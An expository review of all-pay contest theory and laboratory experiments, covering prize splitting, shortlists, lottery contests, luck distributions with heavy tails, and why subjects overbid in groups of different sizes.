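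With the best prizes, the contestants' combined expected profit also stays at 0.2 when there are four or more of them. Cutting the number from eight to five would therefore reduce total effort without making contestants as a group better off. More generally, Zhang finds that an organiser who can adjust the prizes never gains by turning contestants away at random. Each contestant in the example does, however, make less effort as others join.

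The number of contestants at which several prizes become better than one depends on the cost curve and on how widely abilities vary. If effort x costs x^1.25, which is only slightly convex, a single prize remains best with up to eight contestants. A wider range of abilities also favours a single prize. This helps explain why two prizes are already better with three contestants in Moldovanu and Sela's example, where the ablest contestant is at most twice as able as the weakest, whereas in Zhang's example some contestants have almost no ability.

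Olszewski and Siegel find that in very large contests with convex costs, the organiser should award many prizes that fall gradually in value with rank. If the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, as with x², nearly every contestant should get a prize. An organiser who cares only about the highest efforts should still offer a few prizes of the largest possible size, whatever the cost curve.

### How this fits with the advice for equal contestants

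For equally strong contestants with convex costs, Fang and colleagues recommend equal prizes for everyone but the last. Zhang recommends a single prize, or several prizes that fall with rank. Baranski and Goel connect the two cases with a model that has a limited number of possible abilities, such as "strong" and "weak". If only one ability is possible, everyone knows they are equal, and as the number of possible abilities becomes very large, the model approaches the one in this section.

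Suppose three firms have linear costs, and each values a full licence at either 90 or 100, with equal probability and known only to itself. If the city offers one licence, a firm with a value of 90 chooses a random bid between 0 and 22.5, and a firm with a value of 100 chooses one between 22.5 and 97.5. A firm with the higher value always outbids one with the lower value, and firms randomize only because they may face others with the same value.

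| Values of the three firms | Total effort with 1 full licence | Total effort with 2 half licences |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, and all firms know it | 100 | 100 |
| 90 or 100, known only to the firm itself | 95 | 91 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100, known only to the firm itself | 50 | 25 |

With even slight uncertainty, the two schemes no longer bring equal effort. Two half licences bring less, because firms with a value of 100 can win more easily by outbidding weaker firms, and so make a larger profit. The difference in effort is only 4 percent when values are close together, but winner-take-all brings twice as much when they are spread from 0 to 100.

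With convex costs there is no such tie, so a very small difference in private abilities should not overturn the advice to reward everyone but the last equally, though a large one can. An organiser needs to know both how fast costs rise and how much abilities vary.

Making prizes more unequal can lower effort even with linear costs, if the extra money goes to a prize other than the first. With ten contestants, each either weak or strong, Baranski and Goel's formula implies that moving money from third prize to second reduces total effort if the expected share of weak contestants is above eight ninths. When two contestants are strong, there would then rarely be a third, so a larger second prize would mostly reward a strong contestant for losing to the other.

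### Admitting only a shortlist

An organiser who can judge ability in advance may admit only the strongest applicants. For example, Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, interviews about the top 7 percent of its applicants. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies an organiser who admits a certain number of the strongest registrants. Those admitted know they made the shortlist, but not where they rank on it.

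They conclude that all contestants make their greatest effort when the organiser admits everyone, for any cost curve, distribution of abilities and prizes based on rank. They also calculate effort for 20 registrants and a single prize. As the shortlist gets longer, the highest effort and the total effort either rise throughout or fall and then rise. An organiser with room for only some of the 20 should therefore admit either two or as many as possible.

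These conclusions rest on a mistake about what contestants learn from being shortlisted. Suppose three firms register, the organiser admits two, and one of the three has the median value of 0.5. That firm gets in unless both rivals are stronger, which has probability 1/4. Exactly one rival is stronger with probability 1/2. So if the firm gets in, the other shortlisted firm is stronger with probability (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. Sun and colleagues' formula gives 4/5 because it does not account for a firm's own admission being evidence that its rivals are weak.

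With the correct probabilities, the shortlist in this example raises effort. A firm with a value of 0.5 bids 0.15 if it is shortlisted, compared with 0.08 in an open contest of three, and a firm with a value of 1 bids 0.77 instead of 0.67. Total effort rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, even though one firm can no longer bid. Shortlisted firms have a better chance of winning than before, so a higher bid is more likely to be worthwhile.

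The totals calculated for 20 registrants have the same flaw, because they use the average effort across all ability levels although the admitted contestants are abler than average. If the organiser admits only two of the 20, no equilibrium exists in which abler contestants always bid more, because the ablest would have to bid about 2.2 times what the prize is worth to them and would do better to bid nothing.

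## When luck also affects the ranking

In most real contests, the contestant who makes the most effort can still lose. The firm that lobbies hardest may face an official who has already decided, and a reviewer may misjudge the most careful grant proposal. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) argues that luck matters most among contestants of roughly equal ability, such as rivals in a research race or for a promotion. A little more effort then improves a contestant's chances only slightly, whereas in an all-pay contest it can be enough to turn a certain loss into a win.

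### The lottery contest

In Tullock's lottery contest, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Suppose n contestants compete for a prize of V, and each of one contestant's rivals spends y. If that contestant spends x, its expected payoff is

V × x/(x + (n − 1)y) − x.

The contestant does best where one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. Contestants are alike, so x = y in equilibrium, which gives

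individual effort = V(n − 1)/n²

total effort = V(n − 1)/n.

The table compares these efforts with those in the all-pay contest, for a prize of 100, equally strong contestants and linear costs.

| Measure and contest | 2 contestants | 3 contestants | 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effort, lottery | 25 | 22.2 | 9 |
| Individual effort, all-pay | 50 | 33.3 | 10 |
| Total effort, lottery | 50 | 66.7 | 90 |
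| Total effort, all-pay | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected highest effort, lottery | 25 | 22.2 | 9 |
| Expected highest effort, all-pay | 66.7 | 60 | 52.6 |

With two contestants, average effort in the lottery is half that in the all-pay contest, because putting in slightly more effort than a rival hardly changes the odds. With ten, it is only 10 percent lower than in the all-pay contest. Adding a third contestant to two reduces average individual effort by a third in the all-pay contest but by only a ninth in the lottery, so total effort in the lottery rises.

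The highest efforts remain far apart because contestants in the lottery have no reason to make their effort unpredictable. They all spend the same amount, so each is equally likely to win. Nobody drops out, and each contestant expects a profit of V/n². For a prize of V = 100, that is 25 with two contestants and 1 with ten.

If the prize grows in proportion to the number of contestants, individual effort rises. Two contestants spend 25 each on a prize of 100, while twenty spend 47.5 each on a prize of 1,000. In the all-pay contest, average effort would be 50 in both cases.

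In *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, Drugov and Ryvkin vary the role of luck in the lottery by making the chance of winning depend on effort raised to a power r, where a lower r means more luck. Each contestant's effort is then r × V(n − 1)/n². If r = 0.5, contestants make half as much effort as in the ordinary lottery, however many there are. The formula fails once r is above n/(n − 1), because contestants would then lose money on average.

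### Adding luck to effort

The economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen proposed another model in 1981. Each contestant's result is

result = effort + luck,

and the best result wins. Contestants draw their luck independently from the same distribution, after choosing their effort. Ryvkin and Drugov assume that contestants are equally able and have convex costs. If luck varies enough, there is an equilibrium in which all of them make the same effort and the luckiest wins.

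Extra effort still pays because of near ties. It changes the outcome only if a contestant's luck is almost exactly as good as the best luck among the rivals. Contestants therefore increase their effort until

marginal cost of effort = V × b(n), where b(n) = (n − 1) × ∫ F(x)^(n−2) × f(x)² dx.

Here F(x) is the probability that a contestant's luck is below x, f(x) is the density of luck, and b(n) measures how likely a near tie is. As contestants join, the best luck among a contestant's rivals tends to improve. A near tie then requires the contestant to have very good luck too, so the effect on effort depends on how common very good luck is.

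The table shows six distributions of luck. The cost of effort x is proportional to x². Effort is scaled so that each contestant exerts 50 when there are two, which means total effort starts at 100 in every row.

| Distribution of luck | Individual effort, 3 contestants | Individual effort, 10 contestants | Total effort, 3 contestants | Total effort, 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density rises in a straight line from zero | 60 | 71 | 180 | 711 |
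| Uniform | 50 | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| Normal (bell-shaped) | 50 | 27 | 150 | 273 |
| Density falls in a straight line to zero | 40 | 21 | 120 | 213 |
| Exponential | 33 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Power law | 25 | 2.7 | 75 | 27 |

In the first row, good draws are the most common, so near ties become more likely as contestants join, and everyone tries harder. With uniform luck, all draws are equally common and individual effort does not change. With normal luck, adding a third contestant does not change individual effort, but each one after that lowers it.

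The normal distribution is light-tailed, so extremely good draws are very rare. The power law in the last row is heavy-tailed. Half of its draws are above 2, a tenth above 10, and one in a hundred above 100. Half the time, the best draw is more than twice the second best, however many contestants there are. The winner is usually so far ahead that a little more effort by anyone else would not have changed the result.

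Ryvkin and Drugov show that the change in total effort depends on the failure rate of luck, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), which measures how likely luck is to be barely above x, given that it is at least x. If the cost of effort is proportional to its square, total effort rises with the number of contestants when the failure rate rises with x, as it does for normal luck, and falls when the failure rate falls with x, as it does for the power law. Total effort stays the same when the failure rate is constant, as it is for the exponential distribution.

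In the power-law example, an organiser therefore maximises total effort by admitting only two contestants. All the contestants in this example are equally able, so the result, unlike the exclusion principle, does not depend on differences in ability.

A steeper cost curve can reverse the result for total effort, though not for individual effort. If the cost in the power-law example is proportional to x³, individual effort still falls, from 50 to about 12, but total effort rises from 100 to 117 as the contest grows from two contestants to ten. With the steeper curve, contestants cut their effort less as a near tie becomes less likely.

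Effort cannot keep rising in proportion to the number of contestants while the prize stays fixed. Suppose luck is uniformly distributed, the prize is 100, and each contestant's effort costs 5. With ten contestants, each wins 10 on average and makes a profit. With twenty, each would win only 5 on average, and would do better to make no effort and hope for good luck. The equilibrium therefore stops existing before the contest reaches twenty contestants.

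Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, find that effort falls if the distance between any two percentiles of the luck distribution grows. A higher variance alone does not necessarily reduce effort.

### Why heavy tails favour several prizes

With several equal prizes, extra effort matters if it lifts a contestant from just below the cutoff for winning to just above it. An organiser should therefore put the cutoff where results are close together, while keeping each prize large enough to be worth competing for.

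With the power law and ten contestants, the draws in last and ninth place are 0.14 apart on average. Those in third and second place are 5 apart, and the average gap between second and first is infinite. A single prize puts the boundary between first and second place, where extra effort is least likely to change who gets a prize. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, prove that the organiser gets the most effort by giving equal prizes to everyone but the last if the failure rate falls throughout, and by giving a single prize to the winner if it rises throughout.

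The next table shows how much this matters with ten contestants, a fixed budget and a cost proportional to x². The Gumbel distribution is light-tailed and produces the same efforts as the lottery contest with linear costs. In each row, effort with a single prize is 100.

| Distribution of luck | 1 prize | 5 equal prizes | 9 equal prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 100 | 72 | 24 |
| Exponential | 100 | 100 | 100 |
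| Power law | 100 | 300 | 500 |

Many distributions lie between these extremes, with a failure rate that first rises and then falls. In two such examples with ten contestants, Drugov and Ryvkin find that the best number of winners is three in one and four or five in the other. For these distributions, the best number of winners rises or stays the same as contestants join. If luck is symmetric, as in the normal distribution, fewer than half the contestants should win a prize.

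Luck changes the earlier advice to reward everyone but the last when equally strong contestants have convex costs. That advice applies when contestants vary their effort at random, which they no longer need to do when luck affects the ranking. If luck is normally distributed, giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort, however convex the costs are.

Drugov and Ryvkin cite research finding that power laws describe book sales on Amazon fairly well. A publisher that ranks its editors by sales may therefore do better with many bonuses than with one. Loss aversion strengthens the case for sharing the prize money. *The psychology of prizes* (2024) finds that it hurts an organisation that faces light-tailed luck and offers very unequal prizes, but can raise effort when luck is heavy-tailed and prizes are fairly equal.

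### Testing the effect of group size

In *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, List, van Soest and colleagues tested whether the distribution of luck determines how individual effort responds to additional contestants. Their theory predicts that effort rises with the number of contestants if good draws are common and falls if they are rare.

In their laboratory experiment, Ryvkin and Drugov set the distribution of luck, using one with a constant density, one with a rising density and one with a falling density. They report that individual effort followed the predicted pattern. In the examples above, these distributions would keep individual effort at 50, raise it to 71 and cut it to 21, respectively, as the contest grows from two contestants to ten. Subjects who always tried harder, or always gave up, when they faced more rivals could not have produced all three patterns.

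Total effort rose with the number of contestants in all three treatments, as Ryvkin and Drugov's theory also predicts. This is weaker support for the theory, because total effort must rise whenever individual effort stays constant or rises. Total effort could easily have fallen only in the treatment with a falling density. All three distributions were light-tailed, so the experiment did not test the more surprising prediction that adding contestants can reduce total effort.

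List and colleagues could not choose the distribution of luck in the field experiment, so they used biological and economic models to work out what the theory predicted there. A mismatch could therefore have meant that the contestants did not behave as predicted, or that the biological models described their luck badly. The 2014 working paper concludes that the theory has "a fair amount of explanatory power" in both experiments, while the 2020 version of *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* reports "substantial support".

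### Reading data from real contests

Ryvkin and Drugov point out that studies of real tournaments usually treat luck as a nuisance and do not estimate its distribution. Without that distribution, it is hard to tell from a rise or fall in effort which model is right. For example, with exponential luck and a cost proportional to x², individual effort falls from 50 to 10 as the contest grows from two contestants to ten, and total effort stays at 100. The all-pay contest with equally strong contestants and linear costs gives the same individual and total effort on average.

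Nor does a rise in individual effort rule out the all-pay model, because a strong newcomer can raise the average there too.

The spread of efforts is more informative. With ten equally able contestants, everyone makes an effort of 10 under exponential luck, while in the all-pay contest most make almost no effort and a few make a great deal. But contestants who differ in ability may also make very different efforts when luck matters, so a wide spread alone does not show that the all-pay model is right. A more direct test is how often the contestant with the highest effort loses, which should never happen in an all-pay contest.

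Researchers also need to know how many rivals contestants expected. About 40,000 teams registered for the Netflix Prize, a programming contest, but many were inactive. Contestants who know how contest sizes vary should expect to be in a larger contest than average, because larger contests have more places. If a contest is equally likely to have two or ten contestants, ten of every twelve places are in ten-person contests, so someone who has a place should think the larger size five times as likely as the smaller.

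Results are a poor measure of effort because they include luck. Suppose luck is normally distributed and everyone's effort stays the same. As the contest grows from two contestants to ten, the average winning result rises from 0.56 to 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, because the best of ten draws tends to be better than the best of two. The winning entry can therefore improve even when every contestant tries less.

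## Laboratory contests with one prize and different group sizes

In a typical laboratory contest, students receive some money, bid for a prize whose value they all know, and play many rounds. The students are equally strong, so in a group of n, total bids should average the value of the prize, V, and individual bids should average V/n.

Rentschler and Turocy (2015), in *Highly Competitive Contests*, note that total bids in laboratory all-pay contests often exceed the prize, especially in early rounds, and that many bids are either zero or close to the full value of the prize. Theory predicts neither the overbidding nor the cluster of very high bids.

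### From four bidders to twelve

In *All-pay auctions*, Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) compared groups of 4, 6, 8 and 12 that stayed together for ten rounds. Bids were well above the prediction at every group size. In *An Experimental Investigation of Overdissipation in the All Pay Auction*, Lugovskyy, Puzzello and Tucker (2008) report that total bids in the groups of four averaged nearly twice the prize. These totals exceeded the prize in 84 percent of rounds, compared with less than half of rounds in the symmetric equilibrium.

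In the later rounds, total overbidding no longer depended on group size. If twelve bidders together spend as much as four, each spends a third as much on average. Average bids therefore fell as groups grew, roughly in the proportion that theory predicts, but from a higher level.

Ten rounds may be too few to learn the game. Lugovskyy and colleagues had groups of four students in New Zealand play 60 rounds for a prize of 1,000 "francs", which they exchanged for dollars at the end. The table shows average total bids, which in theory should be 1,000.

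| Rounds | New groups every round | Same groups throughout | Same groups, negative bids allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2,146 | 1,769 | 1,631 |
| 11–20 | 1,652 | 1,368 | 1,400 |
| 31–40 | 1,228 | 1,247 | 1,110 |
| 51–60 | 1,248 | 1,158 | 998 |

Most of the overbidding disappeared with practice, so short experiments probably exaggerate it. But some subjects still bid more than 1,000 in the last ten rounds, which made them certain to lose money.

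The treatment in the last column tested whether subjects overbid because a bid of zero feels like not taking part. It moved the whole bidding scale down by 1,000, so the lowest bid was −1,000 and guaranteed a gain of 1,000. (The table adds the 1,000 back to each bid.) Subjects chose the lowest bid 44 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when it was zero, and the overbidding eventually disappeared. But they also started with 5,000 francs instead of 65,000, and may have bid less because they had less to spend.

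Davis and Reilly (1998), in *Do too many cooks always spoil the stew?*, also found overbidding in groups of four. In some contests they added a buyer who bids to prevent a monopoly, like the consumer group in the earlier regulator example. The extra contestant lowered the social cost of the contest, as theory predicts, but it was still higher than predicted.

### Two bidders and three

In an experiment published in 2013, Christiane Ernst and Christian Thöni had 52 first-year students at the University of St. Gallen bid in groups of two or three for a prize of 100 points, worth one Swiss franc. Each student played ten rounds in a fixed group, with a full record of past bids, and ten rounds in changing groups, with no information about the results.

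In the fixed groups, the average bid was 42.0 with two bidders and 36.9 with three. The predictions were 50 and 33.3, and neither average differs significantly from its prediction. Pairs spent an average of 84 in total, and groups of three spent 111.

The experiment is too small to measure the effect of a third bidder. One pair's bids averaged 5 over the ten rounds and another's averaged 93. If students had drawn their bids independently from the equilibrium distribution, the standard deviation of the pair averages would have been about 6, but it was 22. Some pairs evidently settled into low bids and others into high ones. With only 14 pairs and 8 groups of three, the difference of 5 between the average bids has a margin of error of about 14. The data are compatible with no effect and also with the predicted fall of 17.

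Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, studied only pairs. Each of the 50 subjects played 30 rounds against changing opponents. The prize was 13 and bids had to be whole numbers, so the predicted average bid was 6. The actual average was 5.96.

Allison and colleagues noticed that experiments found overbidding with three or more bidders but not with two. They suggest that people overbid when prizes are scarce, and they designed their contests with two prizes to test this idea. The next table compares total bids for one prize.

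| Experiment | Bidders | Rounds | Total bids as a percentage of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potters and colleagues | 2 | 30 | 92 |
| Ernst and Thöni, fixed groups | 2 | 10 | 84 |
| Ernst and Thöni, fixed groups | 3 | 10 | 111 |
| Allison and colleagues | 3 | 40 | 128 |
| Lugovskyy and colleagues, fixed groups | 4 | 60 | 137 |
| Gneezy and Smorodinsky | 4 | 10 | 194 |

Total bids rise with group size in this table, but the experiments also differ in length, payment and the rules for forming groups. Pairs also overbid in one of Rentschler and Turocy's treatments, where each bidder valued the prize at 15 or 30 with equal probability and did not know the rival's value. Even in the second half of 40 rounds, each pair's bids totalled 26.0 on average, compared with a predicted 18.75.

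### A contest in two stages

*Competitive Burnout* (Amegashie, Cadsby and Song, 2005) reports an experiment in which individuals bid more when they had more rivals. Groups of either four or eight people competed for one prize in two stages. The two highest bidders in the first stage went on to the second, where the higher bid won. Each person had a single fixed allowance to cover both stages.

This contest has many equilibria. If everyone spends, for example, 40 percent of the allowance in the first stage, no contestant gains by being the only one to spend slightly more, because that person reaches the second stage with less left than the opponent. But two contestants who raise their first-stage bids together take both places in the second stage. This opportunity disappears only when all contestants spend the whole allowance in the first stage.

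In the later rounds, groups of eight came close to spending everything in the first stage, while groups of four did not. Amegashie and colleagues argue that holding something back is riskier with more contestants, because at least two are more likely to raise their bids. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of scarcer places, because the share of contestants who reached the second stage also fell, from a half in groups of four to a quarter in groups of eight.

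### Bids at both extremes

Ernst and Thöni found that bids had two peaks at both group sizes, one at very low bids and one just below 100, with few bids in between. The predicted bids were evenly spread for two bidders and crowded near zero for three. In the fixed groups of two, the standard deviation of bids was 40, compared with a predicted 29.

The peaks come from students who bid low in some rounds and high in others, rather than from some who always bid low and others who always bid high. In the fixed groups, three quarters of the students made bids at least 90 points apart over ten rounds. In Allison and colleagues' three-bidder contests for a prize of 800, 72 percent of subjects made at least one bid below 40 and at least one above 760.

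Theory predicts the low bids better. Ernst and Thöni found that bids shifted from the high peak to the low one in larger groups, and they see the same shift in Gneezy and Smorodinsky's data. In the symmetric equilibrium with four bidders, about 22 percent of bids are below 1 percent of the prize. When Lugovskyy and colleagues formed new groups every round, 24 percent of bids were exactly zero, which is roughly the predicted share of near-zero bids if subjects round tiny bids down to zero.

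In fixed groups, subjects may also bid zero to invite others to bid less. Lugovskyy and colleagues observed that some subjects bid zero several times in a row and gave up when nobody followed. However, Ernst and Thöni's students also bid at both extremes when they could not signal because they learned nothing about one another's bids, so attempts to cooperate cannot be the only reason for extreme bids.

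The theory clearly fails to explain the peak at high bids. In Allison and colleagues' experiment, 17 percent of bids were above 95 percent of the prize value, compared with the predicted 3 percent. These bids are the main reason total bids exceeded the prize.

### Random errors

Confused subjects may bid more or less at random. Potters and colleagues point out that this would not change the average bid with two bidders, because the predicted average is in the middle of the range. With more bidders, the predicted average is below the middle, so random bids raise the average.

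Suppose the prize is 100, a fifth of bids are random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely, and the rest follow the equilibrium. Total bids then average 100 with two bidders, 110 with three, 120 with four and 200 with twelve. Random bidding would therefore explain why only the larger groups overbid. It also fits Rentschler and Turocy's pairs, because their predicted average bid of 9.4 was well below the middle of a range up to 30, so random bids would raise the average.

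The larger groups fit this explanation less well. In this example, overbidding is five times as large with twelve bidders as with four, but in Gneezy and Smorodinsky's later rounds it was about the same for both group sizes. To match that result, subjects in groups of twelve would have to make only a fifth as many errors as those in groups of four. Errors of this kind also cannot explain the early rounds with changing groups in New Zealand, where total bids averaged 2,146. Four people bidding at random between zero and the prize value of 1,000 would spend only 2,000 on average.

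Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *Rent Seeking with Bounded Rationality*, assume more plausibly that people make errors less often when those errors would lose them more. In their model, the likelihood of a bid rises with its expected payoff, given that everyone else makes errors too. The model predicts that total bids exceed the prize and that overbidding increases with the number of bidders. Lugovskyy and colleagues note that Gneezy and Smorodinsky's later rounds do not support the second prediction.

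Random error alone also cannot produce the peak near the prize value. If errors are equally likely at every bid, they only add a constant amount to a distribution that is flat or falling. In the model with costly errors, bids become more common as b rises only if a higher bid increases the expected payoff. Let F(b) again be the probability that a bidder bids b or less, and f(b) the density of bids at b. One more unit of bidding changes the expected payoff by

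V × (n − 1) × F(b)^(n−2) × f(b) − 1.

With two bidders this is V × f(b) − 1. If it is negative at a bid of zero, the density falls as b rises, which makes the expression more negative, so the density keeps falling. If it is positive at a bid of zero, the density keeps rising for the same reason. Bids therefore cannot peak at both ends.

With three or more bidders, the density f falls at first, because F(0) is zero. If it later starts to rise, both F and f are rising, so it must keep rising up to the highest bid the rules allow. Ernst and Thöni allowed bids up to 125, yet the high peak was just below 100. Allison and colleagues' software accepted bids up to 2,000, but only 15 of 1,560 bids were above the prize value of 800. An experiment that capped bids at the value of the prize would be a poor test, since errors could create a peak at the cap.

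### Enjoyment of winning

If people enjoy winning, a prize of 100 may be worth 120 to them. In equilibrium they then bid as if the prize were 120, so total bids average 120 however many bidders there are. This fits Gneezy and Smorodinsky's later rounds, but it also implies that pairs should overbid, which they did not do in Potters and colleagues' experiment.

For a fixed bonus for winning to explain the average total of 1,022 in Allison and colleagues' contests, the prize of 800 would have to feel worth 1,022 to bidders. About 12 percent of bids should then have been above 800, but only 1 percent were. A fixed bonus also only stretches the distribution of bids, so it does not create a second peak.

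Subjects may instead care about how they do compared with others. Lugovskyy and colleagues mention spite, revenge and fairness as likely motives, based on a survey after the experiment, but leave testing them to later research.

### Prospect theory

Ernst and Thöni explain the two peaks with prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk. In this theory, people judge gains and losses separately, and each further unit of either matters less than the one before. If the prize is worth 1, a gain of x feels like x^α, and a loss of x feels like −λ × x^α. People are cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses when α is below 1, and they are loss-averse when λ is above 1.

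A bid b must feel as good on average as a bid of zero, which gives

F(b)^(n−1) = λb^α / ((1 − b)^α + λb^α).

The left side is the chance of winning. Ernst and Thöni estimate that α is 0.301 and λ is 0.873. With these values, losing 10 points feels half as bad as losing 100. A bid of 10 therefore needs a 31 percent chance of winning to be worthwhile, compared with 10 percent for a risk-neutral bidder. With two bidders, the rival must bid below 10 about 31 percent of the time.

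Something similar happens with bids near the top. A student who wins with a bid of 90 gains only 10 points, but this feels half as good as a gain of 100. A 63 percent chance of winning is then enough to make this bid worthwhile, so the rival must bid above 90 about 37 percent of the time. The table compares the standard equilibrium with the one implied by the estimates.

| | 2 bidders, standard | 2 bidders, prospect theory | 3 bidders, standard | 3 bidders, prospect theory |
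|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids below 10 | 10% | 31% | 32% | 56% |
| Bids above 90 | 10% | 37% | 5% | 21% |
| Mean bid | 50 | 53 | 33 | 32 |

The estimates reproduce both peaks and the shift towards low bids when a third bidder joins. They also fit the bids of Allison and colleagues' students in California, which were not used in the estimation. With three bidders and one prize, the formula implies that about 18 percent of bids will be above 95 percent of the prize's value, and the actual figure was 17 percent.

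But prospect theory with these estimates does not explain overbidding. Ernst and Thöni suggest that a λ below 1 can account for high bids in larger groups. A low enough λ would, but at 0.873 the formula implies that total bids fall from 106 with two bidders to 97 with three and 92 with four, whereas in the experiments it was the larger groups that overbid.

The estimate of λ is also hard to interpret. Most experiments with risky choices find a λ above 1. Ernst and Thöni suspect that their students enjoyed winning, which would lower the estimate, because bids depend only on how strongly losses count relative to gains. Students who feel losses twice as strongly as ordinary gains would produce the same estimate if winning made their gains feel about 2.3 times as large. With a standard error of 0.095, λ could also be exactly 1.

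### Endowments, bid limits and small samples

The experimenters gave subjects money to cover their losses, and some subjects may have bid more freely because it did not feel like their own. Potters and colleagues gave each subject 15 points per round, barely more than the prize of 13, and capped bids at 15. Lugovskyy and colleagues usually gave 65 times the value of the prize at the start. They suggest that the small endowment may have held down bids in the Potters experiment, which used pairs. Part of the apparent difference between two bidders and four may therefore come from the difference in endowments.

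Potters and colleagues object that subjects in Davis and Reilly's experiment could run short of cash. A spending limit changes the equilibrium, so the usual prediction is no longer the right standard for measuring overbidding.

The number of bids also overstates how much evidence there is. When groups change every round, everyone in a session influences everyone else, so each session counts as one independent observation. Lugovskyy and colleagues had three sessions with changing groups, and Allison and colleagues had three sessions with a single prize. Fixed groups provide more independent observations, but subjects in them can learn to cooperate or take revenge, which the theory of a single contest leaves out.

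## Laboratory contests with several prizes

Adding contestants to a single-prize contest both raises the number of rivals and lowers the share of contestants who win. Experiments with several prizes can separate these two changes by adding contestants without lowering the share of winners, or by adding a prize without adding contestants.

### Three contests with the same predicted bid

Allison and colleagues did both with 138 students at California Polytechnic State University. Each student played 40 rounds of one of three contests, against new rivals every round. The students knew that they all valued the prizes equally, and the predicted average bid was the same in all three.

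| | 3 bidders, 1 prize of 800 | 3 bidders, 2 prizes of 400 | 6 bidders, 2 prizes of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Predicted mean bid | 266.67 | 266.67 | 266.67 |
| Actual mean bid | 340.73 | 205.29 | 354.16 |
| Total bids as a percentage of the prize money | 128% | 77% | 133% |
| Rounds in which total bids exceeded the prize money | 62% | 21% | 71% |

Doubling the contest, from three bidders and one prize to six bidders and two prizes, hardly changed the average bid, as theory predicts. Splitting the single prize into two lowered the average bid by 40 percent, although theory predicts no change. In the symmetric equilibrium of each contest, total bids exceed the prize money in about half the rounds.

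The difference persisted with practice. Allison and colleagues estimate from the trend over the 40 rounds that total bids were heading towards 121 percent of the prize money with one prize, 79 percent with two half-sized prizes, and 130 percent with six bidders.

They conclude that people overbid when prizes are scarce, and that overbidding disappears when the chance of winning seems high enough. Enjoyment of winning cannot explain this on its own, because it should raise bids in all three contests. The prospect-theory estimates that fitted bids for a single prize also fail to predict bids for two prizes. They imply that 57 percent of these bids should be within 5 percent of a prize's value, but only 5 percent were.

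### Scarcity or a weak response to the odds

The same results could come from students who respond too little to the share of winners. In equilibrium, the average bid should be 33 percent of a prize's value when a third of the bidders win and 67 percent when two thirds win. The actual averages rose much less, from 43 and 44 percent in the two contests where a third won to 51 percent where two thirds won.

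If people bid at random, their bids would average about half the value of a prize. This could explain why only the larger groups overbid for a single prize, and it would also make people underbid when more than half of them win. Any rule of thumb that produces a similar average, such as alternating between high and low bids, would have the same effects. If this explanation is right, people may overbid when prizes are scarce without being more eager to win.

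Random bidding fits the contest with two half-sized prizes quite well. If every amount up to the value of a prize were equally likely, 5 percent of bids would be in the top 5 percent of the range, and 5 percent were. Random bidding does not fit the other two contests, where 17 and 26 percent of bids were that high.

The contests with two prizes also had smaller prizes, 400 each instead of 800, so students may have bid less because of the size of the prizes rather than their number. A contest with three bidders and two prizes of 800 would have separated these explanations.

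Each contest provides only three independent observations, one per session. Total bids, as a share of the prize money, were lower in all three sessions with two half-sized prizes than in any session with a single prize. If the number of prizes made no difference, this would happen one time in 20. The usual two-sided test also counts the opposite result, which gives a probability of 0.1, the lowest possible with three sessions per contest.

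The evidence is stronger across all nine sessions. The three sessions with two half-sized prizes had the three lowest totals, which would happen by chance once in 84 times. This is reasonably good evidence that bidding differed between the contests, but it doesn't explain why.

Overbidding also made dropping out profitable. Four of the 54 students in the six-bidder contest bid less than one token in all 40 rounds. Each kept the full $20 they started with, while the average student in that contest ended with $15.11. With two half-sized prizes, the average student ended with $23.36.

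### Two or four prizes for six bidders

Barut, Kovenock and Noussair (1999), in *A Comparison of Multiple-Unit All-Pay and Winner-Pay Auctions Under Incomplete Information*, also varied the share of winners. Six bidders, who each knew only their own value for a prize, competed for two or four prizes. In theory, total effort is the same in both cases. With m equal prizes, it is m times the expected value of the bidder ranked m + 1 by value. If values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, total effort is 2 × 4/7 with two prizes and 4 × 2/7 with four, both equal to 8/7.

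In the experiment, total bids were higher with two prizes, which supports the idea that scarcity raises bids. Smaller prizes cannot explain the difference, because adding prizes did not divide a fixed budget. There were again only three sessions for each number of prizes.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that overbidding disappears when most bidders can win. Barut and colleagues also ran an auction for four prizes in which only the winners paid. It raised about as much money as the all-pay auction, and both raised more than theory predicts. So bidders seem to have overbid even when two thirds of them won a prize, the same share as in the contest where Allison and colleagues found underbidding. The published 2002 version, which covers 23 sessions, also reports that both auctions raised more than predicted.

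### Half the contestants win, in groups of two and twenty

In *Grading on a Curve, and other Effects of Group Size*, Andreoni and Brownback (2014) made the contest ten times larger while keeping the share of winners at one half. They had in mind a course in which half the students get an A, however many enrol.

Sixty students at the University of California, San Diego, took part in three sessions of 20. In each round, every student learned how much a prize was worth to them, an amount equally likely to be anything up to $20. They bid first against one rival for one prize, then against the other 19 students for ten prizes. Afterwards they saw all the bids but not the other students' values. The analysis uses 15 rounds from each session.

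The two predicted bid curves have a common form. A student who values a prize at v should bid

$10 × the probability that more than half of n randomly drawn values are below v,

where n is the number of contestants. In a pair, both of two values must be below v, so the predicted bid is

b₂(v) = 10 × (v/20)².

In the large contest, at least 11 of 20 values must be below v, which gives

b₂₀(v) = 10 × sum, for k from 11 to 20, of C(20, k) × (v/20)^k × (1 − v/20)^(20−k).

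| Student's value for a prize | Predicted bid in a pair | Predicted bid in the group of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.63 | $0.04 |
| $8.48 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| $10 | $2.50 | $4.12 |
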